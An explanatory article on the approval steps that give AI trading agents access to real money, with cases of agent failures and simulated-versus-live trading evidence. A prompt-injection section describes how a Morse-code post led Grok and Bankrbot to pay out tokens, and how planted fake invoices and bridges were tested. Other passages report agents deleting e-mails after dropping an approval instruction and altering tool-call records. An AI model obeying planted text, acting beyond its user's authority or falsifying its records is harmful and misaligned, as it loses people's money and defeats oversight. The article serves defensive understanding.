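# Human authorisation gates before AI systems gain live access to financial accounts

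## What an authorisation gate is and where it is used

An authorisation gate is the deliberate manual step by which a person gives an AI system access to a financial account that holds real money. Until then, the system only reads data or works with simulated money; afterwards, its orders buy and sell real assets, and its mistakes can lose real money. These gates became a practical matter for ordinary investors in 2026, when several stockbrokers, futures brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges let customers connect AI programs such as Claude and ChatGPT to their accounts. The firms differ over whether a trial with simulated money should come first, and over how much the customer should still have to approve once the AI can spend real money.

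NinjaTrader (2026), a Chicago futures broker with almost 3.9 million users, announced such a connection on 9 September. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The setup guide, NinjaTrader's *Connect Your AI Agent*, lists two web addresses, called Demo and Live. The company advises customers to start with Demo. When a customer gives that address to her AI program, the program opens a NinjaTrader sign-in page in her browser. She signs in, reads a screen that lists what the AI will be able to do and see, and selects Approve. The AI can then look up prices and place orders with simulated money.

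However long the AI works in Demo, and however well, it gains no access to real funds, because its Demo credential does not work on Live. To give it that access, the customer must add the Live address, sign in again and select Approve again. Her approval of the Live connection is the authorisation gate. The AI never sees her password, so it cannot use it to sign in on her behalf.

According to NinjaTrader's *Authentication & Access*, once the customer approves the connection, the AI program receives a pass that expires after about 80 minutes and a second credential, good for about 26 hours, which it uses to get a new pass. Each renewal restarts the 26 hours, so a program that renews at least once a day can stay connected without sending the customer back to the sign-in page, unless she revokes its access.

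### The vocabulary

An agent here is an AI system that uses software tools to place orders or move money. A paper account holds simulated money and usually runs on real market prices; NinjaTrader's Demo accounts are an example. In a live account, orders and payments move real funds. The approver is the person who decides whether the gate opens or whether a particular transaction goes ahead. For a private investor, this is normally the account owner, but in a firm it may be someone who doesn't otherwise use the agent.

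Most of the brokers discussed here connect agents through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. NinjaTrader's *Overview* defines MCP as an open standard through which AI agents reach outside apps and services. The broker runs a server that offers a fixed list of tools, such as place_order and my_portfolio. The AI model picks a tool from the list and fills in the details, and the server checks the customer's permissions before carrying out the request. Through this connection, an agent can do only what the tools allow. NinjaTrader's list has no tool for moving money out of the account, so an agent there can lose a customer's money in the market but cannot send it to anyone.

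Some services instead use a key for their API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program sends requests to another. An API key is a secret string of characters that a program includes with each request to prove which account it acts for. The account owner decides what each key permits, and can let one key read balances and another place trades. Anyone who holds a key can do whatever it permits, so giving an agent a key with trading rights is an authorisation gate, even if the person pasting it into a settings file does not think of it as one.

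A dry run reads the real account and prepares orders but sends none. FinAgent Orchestration, software that links agents to the US stockbroker Robinhood, does dry runs by default. Its *Live Trading with Robinhood* explains that even a live run on a default server sends no orders, and that two gates control access to real trading. Dry runs differ from paper trading, in which a simulator fills the orders and the agent builds up a simulated profit or loss. A dry run produces no such track record because nothing fills its orders, but the agent works from the customer's real holdings.

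Risk limits are fixed checks in code that reject or shrink an order before it goes out. For example, a NinjaTrader customer can cap the number of contracts an agent trades in one session, and NinjaTrader's server then refuses any opening order that would exceed the cap. The consent screen offers this and three other limits when she approves the connection, and all four are off unless she sets them.

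### Three kinds of consent

Companies that sell trading agents often promise a "human in the loop". The phrase covers at least three different acts, which an example can help distinguish. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives "Buy $200 of Ford stock" as a typical instruction to an agent. Suppose a customer wants that purchase every month.

The authorisation gate is the step where an account holder connects an AI agent to her live account. She does this once, when there is no order to review. She is deciding whether the agent should be able to spend her money at all.

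If the agent then prepares an order every month and waits for her to approve it, she is giving transaction approvals, twelve in the first year. Leverate (2026), which supplies software to brokers, built its MCP connection this way. The AI assistant prepares an order and restates the instrument, direction, size, price and effect on the trader's margin (the deposit that backs a leveraged trade). The order goes to the market only after the trader approves it.

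If she does not want twelve interruptions, she can tell the agent once to buy $200 of Ford on the first trading day of each month. This is a standing mandate, which is consent in advance to any transaction within stated limits. Her one decision produces twelve purchases over a year, worth $2,400 in total. Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, reported on 22 October that customers of Interactive Brokers, another large US broker, can similarly write instructions in plain language and have a connected AI submit orders under them without approving each trade.

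The differences matter most when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose it misreads the customer's instruction in March and tries to buy $2,000 of Ford. Under transaction approval, she sees the amount and can refuse. Under a standing mandate, the order is outside what she agreed to, but the mandate alone does not stop it. If the $200 figure appears only in her instructions, only the agent that misread them is there to enforce it. A risk limit of $200 per order, held by the broker, would block the purchase however the agent read her instructions. It would not stop the agent from buying $200 of Ford twice in the same month, since each order would be within the limit, so she would also need a monthly cap. The authorisation gate would not prevent either error, because she had already approved the agent's access in January.

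A person judging one of these systems needs to know which kind of consent the seller means and whose software enforces it. NinjaTrader's product page, *Nina insights*, says that "every action waits for your approval". But its *Safety & Disclosures*, written for testers, says the agent may ask before each action, or may act without confirmation if the customer has set up their AI program that way. NinjaTrader's server attaches a warning flag to six of the seven tools that can change something in the account. Most AI programs can pause when they meet this flag, but whether they do depends on their settings. NinjaTrader therefore enforces the authorisation gate itself but leaves transaction approval to another company's software.

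News reports can also be unclear about when customers must approve an AI agent's trades. The PYMNTS headline *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) is accurate only for customers who have turned off the default setting, which requires them to approve each order.

### How practice varies

NinjaTrader now leaves the gate to its customers, but in the early beta it restricted agents to simulated money and told testers that live access would open later. An older edition of its *Connect Your AI Agent* guide gave only the Demo address, with a reminder in the page's source to add the Live address later. The current guide lists both addresses and no longer carries the beta notice. NinjaTrader does not date its manuals, so the exact day of the change is uncertain.

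The change moved the decision from NinjaTrader to the customer. During the simulated-only beta, NinjaTrader kept the gate closed for everyone. Now each customer decides for herself. NinjaTrader recommends starting on Demo, but none of the steps in its guide depends on having done so, and a customer who enters the Live address on her first afternoon gets the same kind of sign-in as one who has watched her agent for three months. A gate therefore doesn't have to include a trial. Somebody could also run a long trial with no gate, then switch to real money by editing one line of a configuration file, without anyone having to stop and decide.

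Customers can also keep the Demo and Live connections open at once, which weakens the separation between them. A Demo credential still cannot reach a Live account, but the agent now holds a credential for each. NinjaTrader warns that an agent that switches between the two in one conversation may get an error or silently act on the wrong account. A customer who has authorised live access therefore cannot be sure that a practice order will stay in the Demo account.

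The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken divides live access into stages. Its MCP server groups tools into services, and the default set lets an agent place paper trades against live prices but not live orders. A person has to add a service called "trade" before the agent can place live orders, and another called "funding" before it can start a withdrawal. This seems to fit the risks better than a single switch, because losing money on a bad trade is a different harm from sending it to a stranger's address, and many people who want an agent to trade have no reason to let it withdraw. PrimeXBT, a leveraged trading platform, connects AI assistants to both live and demo accounts, but it disables withdrawals and transfers altogether and requires the trader to confirm each order.

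Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May without announcing a paper account, where the agents could make simulated trades. The customer opens a separate account for the agent and deposits money in it, and the agent can trade only with that money. This is called a ring-fenced account. It limits the money the agent can use but not the information it can see to that account, since The Information reported that the agent can also analyse holdings in the customer's other Robinhood accounts. On the same day, the company applied the same idea to payments with a virtual credit card that an agent can use up to a spending limit the customer sets. The customer can choose whether to require their approval for every purchase or for none.

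Opening and funding an account counts as an authorisation gate under the definition, because it is manual and deliberate, and Robinhood's terms state that whoever creates such an account authorises third-party agents to trade in it. It has an advantage over a bare Approve button because the customer has to name a sum, which makes her think about what she could lose. However, she has no record of how this agent behaves. The sum also reliably caps her losses only for some assets. Shares she buys outright can't fall below zero, whereas futures use leverage, and NinjaTrader warns its customers that futures losses can exceed the initial deposit.

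Customers can rehearse before trading at Robinhood, whatever the broker itself offers, by using outside software such as FinAgent Orchestration, which has a dry run. But they have to know they want a rehearsal, and those who need one most are probably the least likely to look for it.

### How many people this affects

The best adoption figures come from Robinhood. Roberts reported in Fortune on 29 September that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access, starting that week, to trading agents that run inside the Robinhood app and need no technical setup. Robinhood (2026) was more cautious the same day, describing the agents as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers", so the 29 million is best read as the size of the audience. By then, over 150,000 customers (about one in 200) had used the more technical version from May to open "agentic accounts", Robinhood's term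 for its ring-fenced accounts for agents. That total is more than double the 70,000 accounts that The Information reported for early July.

Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood said that agents *use its tools* almost 30 million times a day, and looking up a share price or reading a balance counts as using a tool. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 uses per account per day, which is plausible for a program that keeps checking the market but would be very strange for trades by private investors. Robinhood has not said how many of the 30 million were orders.

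More recently, on 27 October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vladimir Tenev, told analysts that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts. He said these accounts start at zero, so every dollar in them is there because a customer chose to move it, according to a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The total is around $1,700 per account if there were still 150,000 accounts, and less if the number had grown. It is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep on the platform.

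Robinhood's numbers don't include people who trade elsewhere. Roberts named eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that let customers connect their own agents through MCP, and thought these firms would probably soon offer built-in agents.

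## What can go wrong once the money is real

Switching off a faulty trading agent does not bring back the money it has already spent. Whoever sold the owner shares or received her payment usually has no duty to undo the deal. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) notes that agents that buy data with cryptocurrency can revise their answers afterwards but cannot reverse the payments.

Real money also changes how other people treat the agent. Nobody gains by tricking an agent out of simulated dollars, so a paper account can run for months without anyone trying to steal from it. Once the agent can pay, strangers have a reason to beg from it, overcharge it or plant instructions where it will read them.

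Software also runs fast enough to repeat a mistake many times before its owner notices. In 2012, a faulty software release cost a stockbroker about $10 million for every minute it ran.

### Which payments a customer can undo

Suppose an agent adds a zero and spends $2,000 when its owner wanted to spend $200. How much she can recover depends on how the agent paid.

If the agent bought shares, the trade usually stands. *Full-access safety*, from the trading-platform company B2Broker, warns customers who connect agents that nobody can undo a filled order. Stock exchanges cancel some trades as "clearly erroneous", but mainly when the price was far from the market, so an order for too many shares at a normal price doesn't usually qualify. She can sell the extra shares, but if the price has fallen by 1% in the meantime, she loses $18 on the extra $1,800 of stock, plus trading costs. Leverage makes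 the mistake more expensive. On a futures contract worth ten times the deposit behind it, the same 1% fall costs a tenth of the deposit.

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. If a cardholder disputes a charge and wins, the merchant has to return the money, sometimes months after the purchase. This process works well for stolen cards and parcels that never arrive. It works less well for an agent's mistake, because the cardholder let the agent buy things and the merchant delivered what it ordered. The bank may also be unable to check the cardholder's claim, since its records show what the agent spent but not what the cardholder told it to do. Speakers at a banking conference discussed this problem in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The US bank Wells Fargo now tells customers that they are responsible for what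 their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

Instant bank transfers are much harder to recover. RTP and FedNow, the two US networks for them, deliver money within seconds and treat each payment as final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back but cannot reverse the payment itself.

A crypto transfer normally involves no bank or card company that could reverse it. Once the blockchain (the shared record of who owns what) has confirmed the transfer, the sender can get the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it.

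Permission to send money is usually more dangerous than permission to trade the same sum. A bad trade in a widely traded share loses a fraction of the money, while a payment to the wrong person can lose all of it. This supports Kraken's decision to require a separate permission for withdrawals.

### Wrong amounts and units

An order contains a number and a unit, and an agent can get either wrong. If a customer wants to buy $200 of a stock priced at $12 and the agent enters "200" in the quantity field, it orders 200 shares, which cost $2,400. Crypto software often records amounts in tiny fractions of a coin, so confusing the units can multiply a payment by a million.

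The best-known case is Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that in February 2026 gave a stranger its entire holding of one cryptocurrency instead of a small tip. Its developer, Nik Pash, works at OpenAI and told the story under his online name, pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. For weeks he had kept the agent "in a box", where it had no access to money and could talk only to him. Then he got bored and, within the same week, gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and access to trading tools. *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, by SolanaFloor, reports that he also told it to make no mistakes.

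Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When people begged from it on X, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent it to one of them and posted a mocking comment.

The agent then crashed after trying to use a tool with a name over 200 characters long, and the AI model's provider rejected every further request in that conversation. Pash had to start a new session, which wiped the agent's working memory, and he told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent recovered the tipping routine from them, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens.

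On 22 February someone on X asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of its token and checked its balance only after the purchase. It assumed it had just bought all 52 million tokens in the balance, and sent them. If it had also checked the balance before buying, it could have subtracted to find the right amount.

Estimates of the loss vary widely. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives the agent's own figure of about a quarter of a million dollars, OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000, and Pash put it at roughly $450,000. All three are paper values. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. That is about 9% of the $441,000, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large sale.

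Pash had never paid for most of those tokens, and trading fees generated by the publicity soon brought the wallet to over $300,000, so some traders suspected a stunt. His technical explanation is detailed and plausible, but the main evidence that it was an accident is his own word.

Pash had deliberately opened an authorisation gate, but it did not help. His weeks of caution could not have exposed this fault, because the agent had no balance to misread while it was confined. He chose to risk $50,000, but strangers' gifts later left the agent in control of tokens worth almost nine times as much on paper. A cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked the payment.

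Sellers can also cause an agent to pay the wrong amount. Chen and colleagues gave 12 current AI models 80 small purchasing tasks each, with simulated sellers but real payments in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Some sellers quoted more than their listed price, and the agents paid the higher price in 60 of 343 such encounters. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra did best, each failing only one task and making no payment or budget errors. The company behind the benchmark also runs the service it used to test the models, and it scored only one run per task.

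Agents sometimes get the recipient wrong. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated banking task in which an agent sent money to "UNKNOWN_IBAN", a placeholder where an account number should have been.

### Test and live settings confused

NinjaTrader's separate credentials keep practice orders out of a live account only until the customer approves the Live connection. After that, the agent has to pick the right connection every time.

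Test data can also end up in a live system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described one such case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight, a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, used test data one weekend in October 2011 to rehearse its recovery from a disaster. When trading began on Monday, one of its desks was still using that data to generate the prices at which it offered to trade, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

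Separate credentials would not have helped, because the correct system was trading on the correct account but using the wrong data. Afterwards, Knight restricted that system and added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery list. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did.

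### Orders that repeat

If the connection fails before an order is confirmed, an agent may send the order again. If the broker received both orders, the customer has bought twice. A worse failure occurs when a program is supposed to stop buying at a target but never updates its count of what it has bought, so it keeps buying. This happened at Knight on 1 August 2012. The software was not AI, but the case shows how quickly an automated system with market access can lose money.

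Knight's order router, SMARS, split each large order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares already traded to determine when to stop sending orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would send orders without stopping.

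In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg, and they reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, so the flag still activated Power Peg there. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to review the work, and nobody did.

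From about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth began sending orders continuously. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop the orders. While the technology team looked for the fault, the system kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This is a standard remedy for a bad release, but the fault was in the previous version, so Power Peg started running on those servers too.

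In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. These positions cost it over $460 million, or about 7% of their combined value. Other investors were also affected, as prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in them.

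The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented this, and that Knight had broken the US rule on brokers' market access. A manager's approval of the launch alone would probably have made no difference, because Knight had spent weeks preparing for that date and a manager who did not know about the eighth server had no reason to refuse. Knight needed someone to compare what was on each server with what the firm had meant to install.

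AI agents also sometimes pay twice for the same data. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, some sellers asked for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought, and the agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. In one task, two Claude models had each made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent when a seller asked for more money for the same document. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the document elsewhere for one cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the seller again and failed the task, although it spent less in total. The error costs almost nothing at these prices, but a customer would not want an agent to make it when paying her suppliers.

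Across all the tasks, Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, and Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Someone who approves an agent after watching it run on one model therefore learns little about how it will behave on another, even one from the same company. If the owner later switches to a cheaper model, little evidence still supports the original approval.

### Actions beyond what the user meant

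An agent can also get every number right and still do something its user never wanted. Suppose she tells it to "reduce my risk", meaning that it should sell a few volatile shares, and it sells everything. She can buy the shares back, but she may still owe tax on the sale. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* includes this problem in a list of risks from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, noting that agents may go beyond the authority the user gave them or beyond what she intended.

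Vague instructions are one cause, but an agent can also lose a clear instruction. Hua and colleagues describe an agent that deleted e-mails belonging to an alignment director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent shortened its conversation history to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software as Lobstar Wilde, and both failures came from information that existed only in a conversation. A customer who types "always ask me before you trade" should not count on that as a safeguard, because the agent may later lose the instruction.

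An authorisation gate can help by withholding some powers, as NinjaTrader does with withdrawals, but the agent can still misuse the tools it has.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, such as a web page, e-mail or invoice, that makes the agent act against its user. An AI model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it does not always keep the two apart. B2Broker warns that an agent with full trading access could move real money in this way before the customer notices, because B2Broker's full-access connection does not ask her to confirm orders. It advises customers not to let such an agent read untrusted material in a session where it can trade.

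The clearest financial case, in May 2026, involved two AI systems. Grok is a chatbot that answers questions publicly on X, and Bankrbot carries out crypto transactions. According to a post described in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok had a wallet because Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it.

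The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which increased the wallet's power to transfer money. He then posted an instruction in Morse code, which Grok decoded and passed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot sent him 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB. They were worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). This attacker was easier to find than most thieves. After people identified and contacted him, 80% of the money was returned, according to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*.

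The attacker did not steal a password or a key. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security for agents that control money, explain why such attacks are hard to stop. They divide these systems into layers, such as the AI's reasoning, its tools, the wallet and the final settlement, and ask whether an attack on one layer can cause harm in another without triggering the second layer's defences. Prompt injection can. The payment instruction passes the wallet's check because it comes from a party with permission to give it, and the check does not reveal that a stranger's message prompted the instruction.

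If the post about Bankr's wallets is right, nobody had to decide that Grok should control money, and a stranger was then able to increase the wallet's powers with a gift. A gate at either point, requiring approval from someone responsible for Grok's account, would probably have prevented the theft.

Recent models resist many of these attacks but not all. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each operated a crypto wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Both ignored a fake invoice. Opus also refused to transfer ownership to a stranger, whereas Haiku reported that it had tried to comply and that a safety filter had blocked it. But both models proposed a deposit to a fake "bridge" (a service for moving coins between blockchains) that the researchers had planted in the documentation. This attack may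 have succeeded because agents have to trust documentation to do their work. A fixed list of approved addresses stopped the deposit. The researchers had told the agents that the wallets were on a test network, which may have made the agents more careful than they would be with real money.

Attackers can also try to talk an agent into a payment directly. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected attempts from a public contest with cash prizes, in which people tried to persuade an AI agent at a simulated bank to pay someone its rules did not allow. He then replayed them against 14 models. Very few led to a forbidden payment, and a fixed check between the model and the payment tool stopped all of those that did. Uchibeke's company makes such a check, so he has an interest in this result, although he has published the data.

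### Stolen credentials

A thief who copies an agent's credential can send his own orders without fooling the agent, and the broker will treat them as the agent's. Using an agent also gives the thief more ways to get the credential, since the owner may keep it in a file that the agent can read, and a planted instruction might get the agent to reveal it. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks warned in September of a similar risk to shoppers' card details.

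A credential that permits trading but not withdrawals is less useful to a thief, but he can still profit from it. For example, he could buy a rarely traded asset cheaply and then make the victim's account buy it from him at an inflated price.

At B2Broker, disconnecting an agent stops it from trading, but a thief with a copy of its access token can continue until the token expires. The company tells customers that it cannot cancel a token it has already issued, and revoking access in the customer's account only prevents new ones. B2Broker keeps token lifetimes short, which limits the damage, but software can place many orders in a few minutes.

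### How well documented the losses are

Few financial losses caused by AI agents are well documented. Hua and colleagues examined nine reported incidents in which agents misbehaved. Only two, Lobstar Wilde and the theft from Grok's wallet, involved payments, and neither involved a bank or a stockbroker. The others included deleted files and e-mails, an unauthorised upload and an insulting article about a programmer.

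Both became public because the agents had a large audience on X and the transfers were on public blockchains, where anyone could look them up. If an agent at a stockbroker buys the same shares twice, the evidence is in a private account statement, and neither the customer nor the broker has much reason to publish it. The public record therefore probably misses most ordinary mistakes, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

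An agent's own account of a loss is poor evidence. Lobstar Wilde's figure for its loss was little more than half the market value of the tokens it gave away. Agents can also tamper with their records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an attack by OpenAI agents on the Hugging Face platform. The agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts that METR reviewed. Someone investigating a loss should start with the records of the broker, bank or blockchain.

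Tests such as the one by Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of which mistakes agents make. Of 960 payment runs, 175 failed, and 110 of these failures were mainly duplicate payments or overpayments. But a customer cannot use these figures to estimate her likely losses, because the researchers deliberately filled the tasks with traps and the purchases cost cents or less.

### What a one-time gate does about each failure

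The table covers the case where a person approves live access once and never reviews it. "Limited" means the failure could still happen, but the approver could have reduced the damage by withholding some of the powers or money. A trial before approval might also expose some of these faults, but the table shows only the effect of the gate itself. In most rows, the failure comes after someone has properly approved access.

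| Failure | Effect of a one-time gate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a practice order to a live account before anyone has approved live access | Prevented | The agent has no credential that works there |
| The agent sends a practice order to a live account after its owner has approved live access | No difference | The agent holds credentials for both accounts |
| A live system trades on test data (Knight, 2011) | No difference | The system already had permission to trade |
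| The agent gets the amount or unit wrong (Lobstar Wilde) | No difference | Pash had opened the gate days earlier, and most of the tokens arrived afterwards |
| The agent repeats an order or payment | No difference | The same permission covers the original and every copy |
| A faulty new release sends unwanted orders (Knight, 2012) | No difference | Knight already had access to the market; a second person's check of that release could have prevented the loss |
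| The agent goes beyond what the user meant | Limited | The approver can withhold some tools, such as withdrawals, but the agent can misuse the rest |
| Prompt injection reaches a wallet that nobody chose to give the agent (Grok) | Probably prevented | Someone would first have had to approve the wallet or its increased powers |
| Prompt injection reaches an agent with approved live access | Limited | The attacker can use only the powers that the approver granted |
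| A thief copies a credential for a paper account | Prevented | The credential does not reach real money |
| A thief copies a credential for a live account | Limited | The thief gets the agent's powers and no more |

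## What a simulated trial can and cannot show

An agent's owner usually hopes a simulated trial will show whether the agent will make a profit and whether it will follow her instructions. A trial of a few months is weak evidence about profit, because luck affects returns more than skill does in that time. It can be good evidence about reliability if she counts errors and deliberately creates the conditions that cause them.

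### Past prices and current prices

A backtest runs an agent on past prices and can cover ten years of trading in an afternoon. Paper trading runs the agent on live prices, so a month of trading takes a month. A seller who quotes a "simulated return" may mean either.

Information from the future can easily leak into a backtest. US companies often publish news just after the stock market closes at 16:00. If a backtest files a headline from 16:05 under that day's date, the agent can "buy" at the 16:00 price using news that nobody had yet. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured the effect with a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. With headlines filed by date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 0.07%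 per trade.

An agent trading in a paper account runs in real time, so it cannot use news from the future. The disadvantage is that the owner cannot rerun last month with a better agent.

Backtesting and paper trading can give different returns even over the same dates. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both methods to test 14 trading programs between 4 June and 21 September 2026. Some programs used language models and others used older kinds of machine learning. The two returns differed by 6.25 percentage points on average. A program built on the language model Qwen had the biggest gap, making 11% in the backtest and 38% in paper trading. Ten of the 14 did better in paper trading, so the backtests were not consistently too optimistic.

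### What changes when the orders are real

A real order needs someone to trade with, but in paper trading the broker's software decides whether the order would have gone through and at what price. Interactive Brokers' *I received an execution in my Paper Trader account* explains that the firm has to simulate the exchange as well as the trader, so its paper prices cannot exactly match the market.

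Many simulators fill, or complete, every order immediately at the displayed price. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a simulated market, *TradeArena*, in which an agent's average return fell as the fills became less ideal. With ideal fills, the market filled 97% of the agent's orders and the average return was 48.6%. Under more realistic rules, it filled 88% and the return fell to 42.3%. With added delays, it filled 72% and the return fell to 33.0%.

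Large orders also move the price (market impact), but a paper order can't, because it never reaches the market. A simulator that fills a large sale at the last quoted price can therefore greatly overstate the proceeds, as it would have for Lobstar Wilde's tokens, which sold for about 9% of their market value.

Fees can turn a profit into a loss if the agent trades often. The exchange in the tests by Yu and colleagues charged 0.10% per ordinary purchase or sale. At that rate, an agent that buys and sells $1,000 of a coin once a day pays $730 a year. An investor who bets against a share also normally pays to borrow it, but Alpaca's *Paper Trading* states that this US broker's simulator does not yet include borrowing fees.

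A simulated trial can understate the risk of leveraged trading. Exchanges liquidate, or close, a leveraged position when it loses most of its deposit. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a platform run by their company, where customers' agents traded crypto futures, mostly with simulated money. The simulator had no slippage and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. An agent could therefore survive a simulated price fall that would have wiped out its position in a live account.

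Customers can't always find out what a simulator includes by reading the manual. Coinrule, an automated crypto trading service, gives contradictory descriptions of its paper accounts. *Switching from paper to live* lists paper fees as "estimated" and slippage as a "model estimate", whereas *Paper trading explained* describes a simulator with neither. A customer can settle the question about fees in a minute by placing one paper order and checking whether the balance falls by more than the price.

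A live broker can reject an order, fill only part of it or fail to answer. If the simulator never does any of these things, the owner has not seen how the agent reacts to them.

For small orders in heavily traded shares, these differences may not matter much. One poster in *Paper Trading market orders fill delay*, a thread on Alpaca's forum, compared paper and live accounts and concluded that their results are generally similar over a reasonable number of orders. Some live orders filled at better prices than on paper and others at worse ones.

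Yu and colleagues provide the best direct comparison. They gave real money to four of their programs from 24 August to 21 September and kept running the same programs on paper. Three of the four did worse live, and the gap between the intended price and the actual price was nearly six times as large live as on paper. Only the Qwen program made money, earning 3.7% live and 10.1% on paper, while holding Bitcoin earned 11.6%. Paper results were still closer than backtests to the live results, but only by about 9% for total return.

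Execution may not explain the whole 6.4-point gap. Language models also make random choices, so two copies of the same agent may buy different things. Wang found that two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in a random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. The Qwen program's paper and live results could differ by this much even if the simulator were perfect.

### Why a good return proves little

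Suppose an agent makes 8% in a three-month simulated trial. How well its owner can tell whether this was skill or luck depends on how much the agent's returns vary and how long the trial lasted.

The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns (roughly, how far a typical year is from the average). A strategy that beats cash by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. Sustaining that ratio for many years would be a very good result.

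Averaging over more years makes luck cancel out, but slowly. After a number of years, the uncertainty in the average return is the standard deviation divided by the square root of that number. Dividing the average return by its uncertainty gives a figure called t, so:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, because a strategy with no skill gets that far from zero, in either direction, only about one time in 20. After about four years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has only an even chance of reaching that threshold. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years to have the same chance.

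Over a three-month trial, an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1 gives t = 0.5. An agent with no skill would do at least that well about 31% of the time, and an agent whose true ratio is 1 would do worse than cash about 31% of the time. An owner who opens the gate after a good quarter and keeps it closed after a bad one is therefore deciding only slightly better than chance.

In 26 of Wang's backtests of real agents, each covering about a year, the range of plausible Sharpe ratios was typically 3.9 wide, which matches the formula's prediction. An agent that scored 1 might have a true Sharpe ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3.

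Running many agents at once does not fully solve the problem, because they all trade in the same market. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as separate evidence made their margins of error about 2.5 times too small. They also ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one pair, one agent lost $88 while the other made $21. An owner can measure this kind of luck by running two identical copies of her agent and comparing their results. If a new version beats the old one by less than the copies differ, she has no reason to think it is better.

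Market conditions can also make a model look skilled. All six models that Wang tested lost less on average than the US stock market in 2022, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. The same caution cost them money in 2020. They held 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery. Someone who saw only the 2022 results might have concluded that the models were good at managing risk.

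### Choosing the best of many attempts

Most people test several versions of an agent, changing the prompt, model or settings, and keep whichever worked best. This produces impressive results even if none of the versions has any skill.

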